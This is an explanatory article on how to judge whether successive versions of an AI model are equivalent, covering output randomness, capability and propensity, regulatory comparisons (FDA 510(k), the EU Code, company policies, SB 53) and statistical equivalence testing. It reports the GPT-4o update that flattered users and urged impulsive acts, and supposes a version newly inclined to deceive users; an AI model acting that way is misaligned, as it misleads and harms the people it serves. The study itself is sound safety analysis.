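# Measuring whether successive versions of an AI model are equivalent in capability and behavior

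## What does it mean to call two versions of an AI model equivalent?

Broadly, two versions of an AI model are equivalent when someone could swap one for the other without making a difference that matters. Which differences matter depends on who is asking. A company that runs its customer service on a language model wants the new version to give the same sort of answers as the old one. A regulator who has read a safety assessment of the old version wants to know whether its conclusions apply to the new one or the developer has to repeat the assessment. The question comes up often because developers update their models often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT, within a year of the model's launch.

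Rerunning every test after every update would be slow, and much of the work would be redundant. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what one may conclude from AI test results, proposes re-examining only the parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changes. Testers can often reuse the task definitions and scoring procedures, but claims about what the model outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially. Old evidence does not apply to the new version by default. Someone has to argue that it does, and one way is to claim that the two versions are equivalent. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what AI providers disclose about updates, includes two more basic questions in its checklist, namely whether the published documentation names the exact version that the developer evaluated and whether the developer repeats the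 safety evaluation when it updates the model.

### What changes from one version to the next

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers set the weights in two stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adjusts the weights using examples of good answers and rewards for desirable outputs. A developer can later pretrain a new base model, or keep the old one and redo only the post-training. OpenAI did new post-training for each of its GPT-4o updates.

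The remaining changes leave the weights alone. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. It can add tools, such as web search or a place to store notes. It can also let the model use more computation to work through more intermediate steps before answering, or it can change the safeguards. For example, Anthropic revised a safeguard on one of its 2026 Claude models after release, so that certain requests about developing advanced language models now go to a different Claude model.

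"Model version" therefore means here one fixed set of weights together with the settings, system prompt, tools and safeguards with which the developer releases it. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) uses the word "version" in much the same way: changing the fine-tuning, tools or safety measures creates a different version of the same model. The reference model is the earlier, already assessed version in a comparison.

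### Why one version gives different answers to one prompt

Even an unchanged version of a model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Together, these steps give every possible answer some probability, and these probabilities make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. Two people who type the same question each get a separate draw from this distribution.

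The same prompt can produce different texts even when an operator sets the "temperature" to zero. That setting makes the software always choose the most likely token, so in theory the text should be the same every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues drew 1,000 answers at temperature zero from one openly available model, all to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

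The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a difference in the last digits can swap them. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers by using software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. This software runs more slowly. In one trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

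A difference between two transcripts is weak evidence that two versions differ. A tester first has to know how much the reference model's output varies from one run to the next.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A capability is something a model can do when someone seriously tries to get it to. A propensity is something a model tends to do in ordinary use. A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use, such as training the model to refuse some requests, using a classifier (a separate AI system) to screen requests and block some of them, or restricting access.

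Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference between capability and propensity in formulas. For capability they take a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

Here θ is the model's capability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* a number that sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. For a propensity the task has a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ, and, up to a scaling factor,

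$$P \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

which is high only when θ lies between the two limits. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10; a model has to sit somewhere between them to pick the best bet. In their experiments, systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in how well they did.

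A model's capability can change even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 played a deck-building computer game better when Anthropic gave it files for keeping notes. The files improved its play three times as much as they improved the play of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so evaluators cannot predict how much a new tool will help a new version from how much it helped the old one.

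The best-known change of propensity is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Among other changes, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Before launch, the company's standard tests had "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Within days the company softened the effect with a new system prompt and then restored the earlier version. The update also brought in fresher data and changes to memory, so it did not change propensity alone, but users noticed a change in what the model tended to do.

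Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the clearest example of versions that differ only in their safeguards. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use, and its classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

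The categories overlap in the case of refusal training, which is intended as a safeguard but works by changing the model's weights to produce a propensity to refuse. A test that counts refusals as failures can therefore understate the model's capability.

### Six senses of "equivalent"

People who call two versions equivalent may mean any of the following:

1. The weights are identical.
2. The output distribution is the same on every possible input.
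3. The output distribution is the same on the inputs that people actually send.
4. On a given test, both versions get the same items right and the same items wrong.
5. On a given test, both versions get the same total score.
6. Both versions carry the same level of risk.

The list runs roughly from strict to loose. Rounding aside, identical weights guarantee identical output distributions only if the prompt, tools, settings and safeguards are also identical. Agreement on everyday inputs predicts agreement on a test only if the test items resemble those inputs. Agreement on every test item guarantees an equal total score. Equality of risk differs from the other five kinds of equivalence because risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, which depend on the users and surroundings as well as the model. Each of the other five can hold when risk differs, or fail when risk is equal.

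Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic judged only one of them fit for the public. Conversely, an engineer could reorder the artificial neurons inside a network, along with all their connections. The stored weights would no longer match the original's, but the network would compute the same thing and be exactly as dangerous as before.

Two versions of a model can give identical outputs on every input and still differ in the risks they pose. Suppose a developer keeps one version on its own servers and publishes the weights of the other for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that people can remove the safeguards of a downloadable model more easily and use it where nobody is monitoring, and that the developer cannot recall it. Conversely, a version that has switched to British spelling has a different output distribution on almost every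 English prompt but is no less safe.

A comparison on everyday inputs can miss differences that are rare but serious. Suppose a service receives a billion prompts a day, and one in a million asks for serious help with a weapon. If the old version refuses these and the new one complies, the two respond the same way to 99.9999% of prompts, yet the new version gives dangerous help a thousand times a day. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never trigger the switch to the older model, and that in those sessions its performance is "effectively the same" as that of Mythos 5. That is true and useful for customers, but the difference in risk lies in the other sessions.

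One can count such disagreements directly. A statistic in *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, is the share of requests on which consecutive versions choose a different outcome:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_i],$$

where *n* is the number of requests tried, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are what the older and the newer version do with request number *i* (answer, abstain, pass it to a human, or authorise an action), and the term in the sum is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. *RADE* comes with two warnings about it. A difference may be an improvement, and the figure misses a changed answer when the type of outcome stays the same. Randomness adds a complication. If a model answers a certain request nine times in ten and refuses it otherwise, two independent runs of that one unchanged model will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

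Two versions of a model can get the same test items wrong in different ways. Suppose both answer the same 90 of 100 medical questions correctly, but on the other ten, one outputs "I don't know" and the other outputs a made-up dosage. Their scores match on every item, yet only the version that makes up dosages is likely to hurt somebody. Versions can also get different items wrong without affecting patients, for example if the new version's ten errors are all on questions about sonnets.

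Two versions can also have the same total score but differ widely by subject. Suppose a test has 50 questions on poetry and 50 on virology. The old version gets 45 poetry and 15 virology questions right, and the new one gets 15 and 45. Both score 60, but their churn, the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, is at least 60%, and the new version answers three times as many virology questions correctly. A version that got 50 poetry and 15 virology questions right would score 65, so it would not count as equivalent by total score, even though it would add no danger from virology.

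Risk can also stay level because two changes cancel out, as when a developer makes a model more capable and strengthens its safeguards to match. This balance lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board) for Fable 5 by launch, but Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

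### The same, or no worse?

A regulator usually needs only a one-sided claim, that the new version is no more dangerous than the reference model. A new version that gives dangerous help half as often as the old one is not equivalent to it, but the difference is no reason for a safety objection. Write *R* for the level of risk and δ for the equivalence margin, the largest difference that will count as immaterial. The two-sided claim is |*R*new − *R*old| ≤ δ. The one-sided claim is only *R*new ≤ *R*old + δ, which a large fall in risk satisfies. The name of the EU Code's category of "similarly safe or safer" models suggests a one-sided standard, and under US law a medical device can likewise be better than the one to which its maker claims "substantial equivalence".

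A new version that is better than the old one is not equivalent to it in the two-sided sense, but it can still meet a requirement to be no worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares versions of essay-marking models in five cases and tests statistically whether a standard measure of agreement in marking stayed the same within a margin. None of the five passed. Agreement rose by an estimated 0.025 to 0.059 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and fell by an estimated 0.090 to 0.128 from 4.5 to 4.6. A school that required only that marking be no less reliable than before could have accepted the first update but not the second.

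Evaluators have to decide the safe direction separately for each measure. Greater skill at finding software flaws helps people who defend networks, but it also makes attackers more dangerous. Some measures have no safe direction. The severity of the marking shifted in all five comparisons in *LLM Judges as Raters*, and a marker can be too harsh or too lenient. The same is true of any propensity with what Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe as an ideal band. For example, a model can flatter too much or be needlessly cold, and it can refuse too little or too much. The two-sided claim is the right one for these measures.

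Neither kind of claim extends across a series of updates, because differences smaller than the margin can accumulate. If each of ten updates raises the risk by just under the margin, every update passes, but the last version's risk is nearly ten margins higher than the first's.

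## Where do rules and company policies already rest on such a comparison?

### Medical devices in the United States

Since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, US law has let manufacturers bring a new medical device to market by comparing it with an old one. The law sorts devices into three classes by how much regulation they need. A device in Class III, the strictest, typically needs premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for which the manufacturer must demonstrate independently that the device is safe and effective. New devices start in Class III by default, but a manufacturer can get one out by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already lawfully on the market without premarket approval. The manufacturer must submit this claim to the FDA in a filing called a 510(k), after a section of the statute, at least 90 days before the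 device goes on sale. If the FDA accepts the claim, the new device joins the predicate's class and must meet the same requirements.

The FDA, in *The 510(k) Program* (2014), its guidance on these reviews, quotes the legal test. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that clear two further hurdles. The manufacturer's data must demonstrate that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market, and the device must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness" from the predicate. In symbols,

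$$\text{equivalent} = U \land \big(T \lor (D \land \lnot Q)\big),$$

where *U* stands for the same intended use, *T* for the same technology, *D* for adequate data and *Q* for different questions. The technology counts as different only if there is a significant change in the materials, design, energy source or other features.

The FDA can accept a comparison because it relies partly on its own earlier finding that the predicate is safe and effective. That finding doesn't help with a question that never came up for the predicate, however good the comparison data are. Suppose a nurse sets the dose on an old infusion pump, while software chooses the dose on the new one. Comparing how accurately the two pumps deliver a dose cannot show whether the software chooses well. The FDA reasons similarly about intended use. A new group of patients or a new disease is not always a new intended use, but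 it is one if the difference may affect safety or effectiveness and a comparison with the predicate cannot adequately evaluate it.

Under the FDA's rules, a device can be "equivalent" to another without being identical to it. The FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a 1986 memorandum that the 2014 guidance replaced, quotes a congressional committee that wanted the term to cover more than identical devices but not every device with the same purpose. The committee also wanted the term read narrowly wherever safety and effectiveness required it. In practice, the more the two devices differ, the more evidence is needed. A description of materials and specifications is typically enough for what they have in common, and the FDA concentrates on how the differences affect safety and effectiveness. By law, it may request only the minimum information it needs to decide, but this limit does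 not lower the standard.

The FDA also distinguishes between two reasons for rejecting a claim of equivalence. A device stays in Class III if it has no predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety. Its maker must then seek premarket approval or, if the device is eligible, use the De Novo route. If the only problem is insufficient data, the maker can file again with better data. AI regulators would need the same distinction. For example, a new version would need a new assessment if it could move money between bank accounts when the reference model could only write text, whereas a version tested on too few questions would only need to be tested on more.

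Small differences can accumulate under the 510(k) scheme too. A device that the FDA cleared through a 510(k) can serve as the predicate for a later device. A manufacturer can therefore compare device C with device B, which reached the market by comparison with device A, and nobody has to compare C with A. Device A may never have gone through such a review, since devices lawfully on sale before 28 May 1976 also count as predicates.

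### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice contains the closest counterpart for AI. The Code is voluntary, but providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and adds that xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. This chapter applies only to providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means large-scale harm that the most capable models make possible. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

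*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the comparison in Appendix 2 of the chapter. Every provider has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a new version could qualify as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. In these comparisons "model" means a single version, although elsewhere in the chapter it generally covers all versions together.

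The provider first needs a safe reference model. This model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have been through the full process of risk assessment and mitigation. In the second case, the provider must also have judged the model's risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, must have received its Model Report. In both cases, the provider must know enough about the model's characteristics and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Much like the May 1976 date for medical devices, the July 2025 date lets older products serve as a standard without having gone through the new process. The date matters less for AI, because a provider's newest flagship will rarely score as low on dangerous capabilities as a model from before July 2025.

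The new version then counts as similarly safe or safer with regard to a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider does not foresee any materially different scenario in which the new version could bring about the harm.
2. On suitable lightweight benchmarks, the new version's scores are all lower than the reference model's or equal to them, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
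3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards or the like that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has grown.

The condition about scenarios serves the same purpose as "different questions" in the device test. If the reference model could only answer questions and the new version can operate a computer, the new version could cause harm in new ways that a biology quiz doesn't test, even if the two models' scores are equal. The condition about scores is one-sided, as the name of the category suggests. The condition about known differences is easier to meet for a provider that has looked less closely at its new version, because it will know of fewer differences.

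The text gives no number for "negligible" or "minor", though the numbers chosen would greatly affect which versions pass. Suppose a provider compares two equally capable versions on ten benchmarks. By chance, the new version will score higher on about half of them. Ignoring ties and treating the benchmarks as independent, the probability that it scores no higher on any of the ten is about one in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰). Without some allowance for small differences, almost no version would pass, not even an exact copy of the reference model, but a generous allowance could let a somewhat more dangerous version pass.

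The Code also requires a safety margin that is wide enough to cover uncertainty, for instance about the reference model or about errors of measurement. This margin works in the opposite direction from the allowance for negligible differences. Write *d* for the new version's score minus the reference model's, *m* for the safety margin and, as before, δ for the equivalence margin. One natural way to combine them is to require

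$$d + m \le \delta.$$

If δ is one point and *m* is three, the new version has to score at least two points lower than the reference model. With the same δ and an *m* of half a point, it may score up to half a point higher. Since the Code lets each provider choose both numbers, two providers with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

Similarly-safe status excuses a provider from much less than a 510(k) clearance does, since the clearance takes the place of an independent demonstration of safety. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the provider still has to evaluate the new version, decide whether its risks are acceptable in absolute terms, and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies both the choice of reference model and the claim of similar safety. A version that qualified as similarly safe can apparently serve as the next reference model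 if it has completed the full process, but each version also has to pass a test that does not depend on the one before, which gives some protection against drift.

The status brings relief from four duties:

- The provider does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk.
- After release, it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, to that version's chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out) and to the variant with the fewest safeguards.
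- It does not have to update the Model Report every six months. This duty applies only to a provider's most capable models, and for this relief the new version has to qualify for every risk that the provider has identified.
- It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. A provider whose models all qualify does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

Three of these four duties exist so that people outside the company can examine a model or read about it. A provider that claims equivalence therefore avoids scrutiny from some of the people most likely to notice if the claim is wrong. The relief is easier to defend when an outside team has already examined the reference model closely and the new version barely differs from it than when the reference model qualified only because it was on the market before July 2025.

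A provider that is exempt from the six-monthly update must still update the Model Report under Measure 7.6 whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined the case for treating the risks as acceptable. The measure's examples include further post-training, access to more tools, and more computation at the time of use. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update and the full risk assessment before it releases the changed version, though it may reuse whatever parts of the old assessment are still appropriate. The measure has two other exceptions to the six-monthly rule. One covers a model whose capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (roughly, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) have not changed since the last report, and the other covers a provider that will release a more capable model within a month.

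The reference model can also stop qualifying as safe, for example because new evidence shows that its risks were not acceptable. The provider then has to find another safe reference model that the new version matches, or take on the duties that the comparison had exempted it from.

The chapter also uses a comparison to decide whether its rules on protecting a model from theft apply. A provider does not have to follow them if its model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Here the reference is somebody else's model, and nobody has to judge it safe. The exemption presumably exists because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free.

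The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission says is meant to help signatories apply the Code coherently. The drafters had urged the Office to keep issuing guidance. Any working definition of "negligible" would have to come from the Office or from the justifications in the Model Reports. Providers send these reports to the Office, and those that use the category do not have to publish even a summary. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell which providers have used it or how large a difference they treated as negligible.

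### Company policies

Anthropic's policy used to include a numerical threshold for this comparison. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company ran a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if it showed at least four times the "Effective Compute" on automated tests in areas relevant to risk, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

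Effective Compute converts a gain in performance into the amount of extra training computation that would have produced it. Suppose *f*(*C*) is the performance that the developer would have reached by training the old model with an amount of computation *C*. If the old model used *C*₀ and the new one performs at level *s*, the increase in Effective Compute is

$$K = \frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C_0}.$$

A new model can reach *K* = 4 with no extra computation if better algorithms make it perform as well as the old one would have with four times as much. The resulting gain in test points depends on how quickly scores rise with computation. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so it adds ten points if each doubling adds five, but only one point if each adds half a point, and random variation in scores could easily hide a gain that small. Anthropic called the measure an open research question and planned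 to track it during pretraining. It had no comparable measure for later improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompting, so it counted months instead.

Under this rule, Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, rather than the one released just before, so a run of small updates could not add up unnoticed. But the rule tested only capability, so a version with the same skills and a new tendency to deceive its users would not have counted as notably more capable. The same policy used a stricter comparison for another purpose. If one model required the company's higher standard of security and Anthropic had not yet put that standard in place, it would not train another with "comparable or greater" capabilities, which it defined, with no margin, as one times the Effective Compute or more.

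Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models the company had tested and the level of capability that would require stronger safeguards. According to the changelog to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It also let improvements accumulate for six months instead of three before retesting, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

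Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still listed as current on 2 December, gives no number for this comparison. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Those risks concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Under version 2.2, the comparison determined whether a model had a comprehensive assessment at all, but it now determines whether Anthropic publishes a separate analysis before the next regular report. Anthropic also now compares a new model with all the models it has publicly analysed, rather than with one comprehensively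 assessed model.

Anthropic applies a different comparison to models it uses only internally. If it determines that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Because this test compares risk instead of capability, a change in a model's propensities could in principle require an analysis even if its skills stayed the same. The policy also contains a one-sided comparison for safeguards. Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as the first ones it introduced for this purpose, though it may change the details.

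When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5 in capability. The commitment specifies which model to compare against, but whether a new model "clearly" exceeds it remains a matter of judgement.

The other large developers also state their criteria in words. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets several company policies beside the EU Code, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 of September 2025. The OpenAI framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless OpenAI's existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. Its examples include an incremental update that proves unexpectedly capable and a change, such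 as releasing a model's weights, that makes earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI therefore compares a new deployment with what its old reports cover as well as with the old model, which catches changes in risk even when the weights stay the same. Google DeepMind's framework focuses more on capability, calling for a further risk assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

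### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, passed in 2025, also depends on a comparison between versions. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

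This arrangement lets the developer choose both the measure and the threshold, much as the EU Code does with "negligible", but the Californian criterion has to be public. Outsiders can check later releases against it if the developer specifies what gain on which tests it will treat as substantial, but not if the developer says only that it will use its judgement.

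## How much testing does it take to show that two versions score the same?

An allowance for small differences, such as the EU Code's "negligible" margin of error, is useful only if testers can show that a difference falls within it. Subtracting one score from the other does not show this, because each score comes from a limited set of questions, usually attempted once each, and would shift a little if the tester picked other questions or ran the test again.

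### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose a tester gives the same 100 questions to the reference model and a new version. The new version fails ten questions that the reference model got right and gets right four that the reference model failed, so its score is six points lower. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. That is above the 5% cutoff researchers conventionally use for significance, so the tester reports no significant difference, even though the results are also compatible with a true fall of 12 points.

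A shorter test makes it easier to find no significant difference between two versions. On a ten-question test, the new version could get five questions wrong that the old version got right, with no improvements elsewhere, and the difference would still not be statistically significant. A developer who wants to find no difference therefore has a reason to test as little as possible.

Researchers in other fields often make the mistake of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the researchers had inferred it from a non-significant result. In medicine, *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a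 test for a difference was non-significant. Only 23% of the 88 studies used a suitable test with a margin set beforehand.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard method for showing equivalence comes from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that it matches the original. Volunteers typically take both products at different times, while researchers measure how much of the drug enters the blood and how high its concentration peaks. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie between 80% and 125%. (A confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true values that fit the data.) These limits treat the two products alike even though they aren't equally far from 100%, because if one product reaches 80% of the other's concentration, the other reaches 125% of the first's.

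Patients care about whether the drug works, and blood concentration is a justified stand-in for that because both products contain the same active ingredient, which acts the same way once it is in the blood. Benchmark scores have no such justification as a stand-in for risk, so even when an equivalence test establishes that two scores match, someone still has to argue for what the scores imply about risk.

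The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Schuirmann and Westlake. The tester starts by assuming that the versions differ by at least the equivalence margin δ, then uses one test to try to rule out that the new version scores lower by δ or more, and another to try to rule out that it scores higher by δ or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester may declare equivalence. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. If the true difference is as large as the margin, the procedure wrongly declares equivalence at most 5% of the time.

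In the 100-question example, the interval runs from a fall of 12.1 points to a rise of 0.1. The result is "undetermined" because the tester has shown neither a difference nor equivalence within any reasonable margin. A long test can show both at once. Suppose two versions answer 20,000 questions, disagree on 14% of them and finish 0.6 points apart. That difference is statistically significant, but the versions are also equivalent within two points.

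The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing it use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That may be sensible for a psychology laboratory, but in a safety assessment it would make the amount of extra danger that counts as immaterial depend on the testing budget.

### How many questions

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how long a test has to be. Both models answer the same questions. Each question counts +1 if only the new model gets it right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. When gains and losses balance, the variance of these values is simply the churn *c*, so the standard error of the score difference over *n* questions is √(*c*/*n*). The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side. The measured difference will rarely be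 exactly zero, so the tester also needs some room for luck, and 0.842 standard errors is enough to stay clear of one limit 80% of the time. Setting the margin equal to the sum of the two and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sqrt{c}}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With churn of 14% and a margin of two points, showing that two versions score the same takes 2,164 questions. The number of questions is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin of one point takes four times as many.

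These numbers give an 80% chance of passing only one of TOST's two tests, although Singh presents them as giving that chance for TOST as a whole. Passing both requires the measured difference to stay clear of both limits. With 2,164 questions, two versions with no true difference would pass both only about 60% of the time. The planning formula in Lakens accounts for this by using 1.282 in place of 0.842, which raises the requirement to about 3,000 questions. The formula with 0.842 is right for a one-sided claim that the new version is no worse. The table shows how many questions each claim needs at 14% churn for an 80% chance of success.

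| Margin | "No worse" (one-sided) | "The same" (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,656 | 11,990 |
| 2 points | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| 3 points | 962 | 1,333 |

All these figures assume that the true difference is zero, which is optimistic when the developer has been trying to change the product. If the new version is truly one point worse and the margin is two, that leaves one point of room, and even the one-sided claim needs about 8,700 questions. The requirement grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. For a one-sided claim, a version that is truly one point better has three points of room and needs fewer than 1,000 questions.

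The formula does not include the difficulty of the questions, because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference between their scores or to the noise in it. The 14% in the example is the median churn that Singh found on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the median churn was 4.8%, so a two-point margin needs only 749 questions, even though GPQA is the harder test. The original models' median score was 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as unrelated samples would need 7,727 questions on MMLU.

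Some benchmarks also have too few questions to show equivalence within a narrow margin. MMLU has 14,042, which is plenty, but GPQA's main set has 448. At 4.8% churn, 448 questions are enough for a one-sided margin of about 2.6 points, but not a smaller one.

### What happens to scores when developers compress a model

Singh's data come from compressed copies of models, not from successive versions. Compression here mostly means storing the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers often call the result "near-lossless", which is a claim of equivalence. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each between a compressed copy and its original on one task. The median churn was 12%, while the median change in score was 2.2 points, less than a fifth as large.

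The two scores were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a set of 198 geography questions, on which the compressed copy lost 34 of the original's right answers and gained 34 others. Singh warns that exact ties are more likely on short tests. About 71% of all the comparisons were undetermined at a two-point margin, with neither a significant difference nor equivalence established.

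Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None declared a margin in advance. None came with the question-by-question results that an outsider would need to check it, although three sources released such results for other tasks. Five of the claims gave too little information to assess. Of the other 11, ten rested on enough questions to test for equivalence within a two-point margin, even under pessimistic assumptions about churn, and one was borderline.

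The audit shows how much depends on the margin. Singh first set each source's margin to the largest score change that source reported, and published a count of four claims tested on too few questions. Singh later withdrew the count because a measured change is a result, and none of the sources had adopted it as a tolerance.

### Churn between successive versions

A new version has usually had further training, so it probably differs more from its predecessor than a compressed copy differs from its original. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), the study of successive versions that Singh cites, suggests this is so. It tested two pairs of small open models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark based on MMLU. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, churn was 16.5% with a single attempt at each question, while the average score over repeated attempts rose by only 1.6 points. Singh's median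 churn for compressed copies on the same benchmark is 5.3%, though from only five comparisons.

Cacioli also asked each question ten times, to separate real changes from random ones, and classed 21% of the questions as reliably changed for the Llama pair and 28% for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. These figures are probably too high. For the Llama pair, a difference of two right answers out of ten was enough to count as a reliable change. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten attempts by that same model will differ by at least two right answers about half the time. For the Qwen pair, the number of questions that got worse was no higher than could result from randomly shuffling the version labels.

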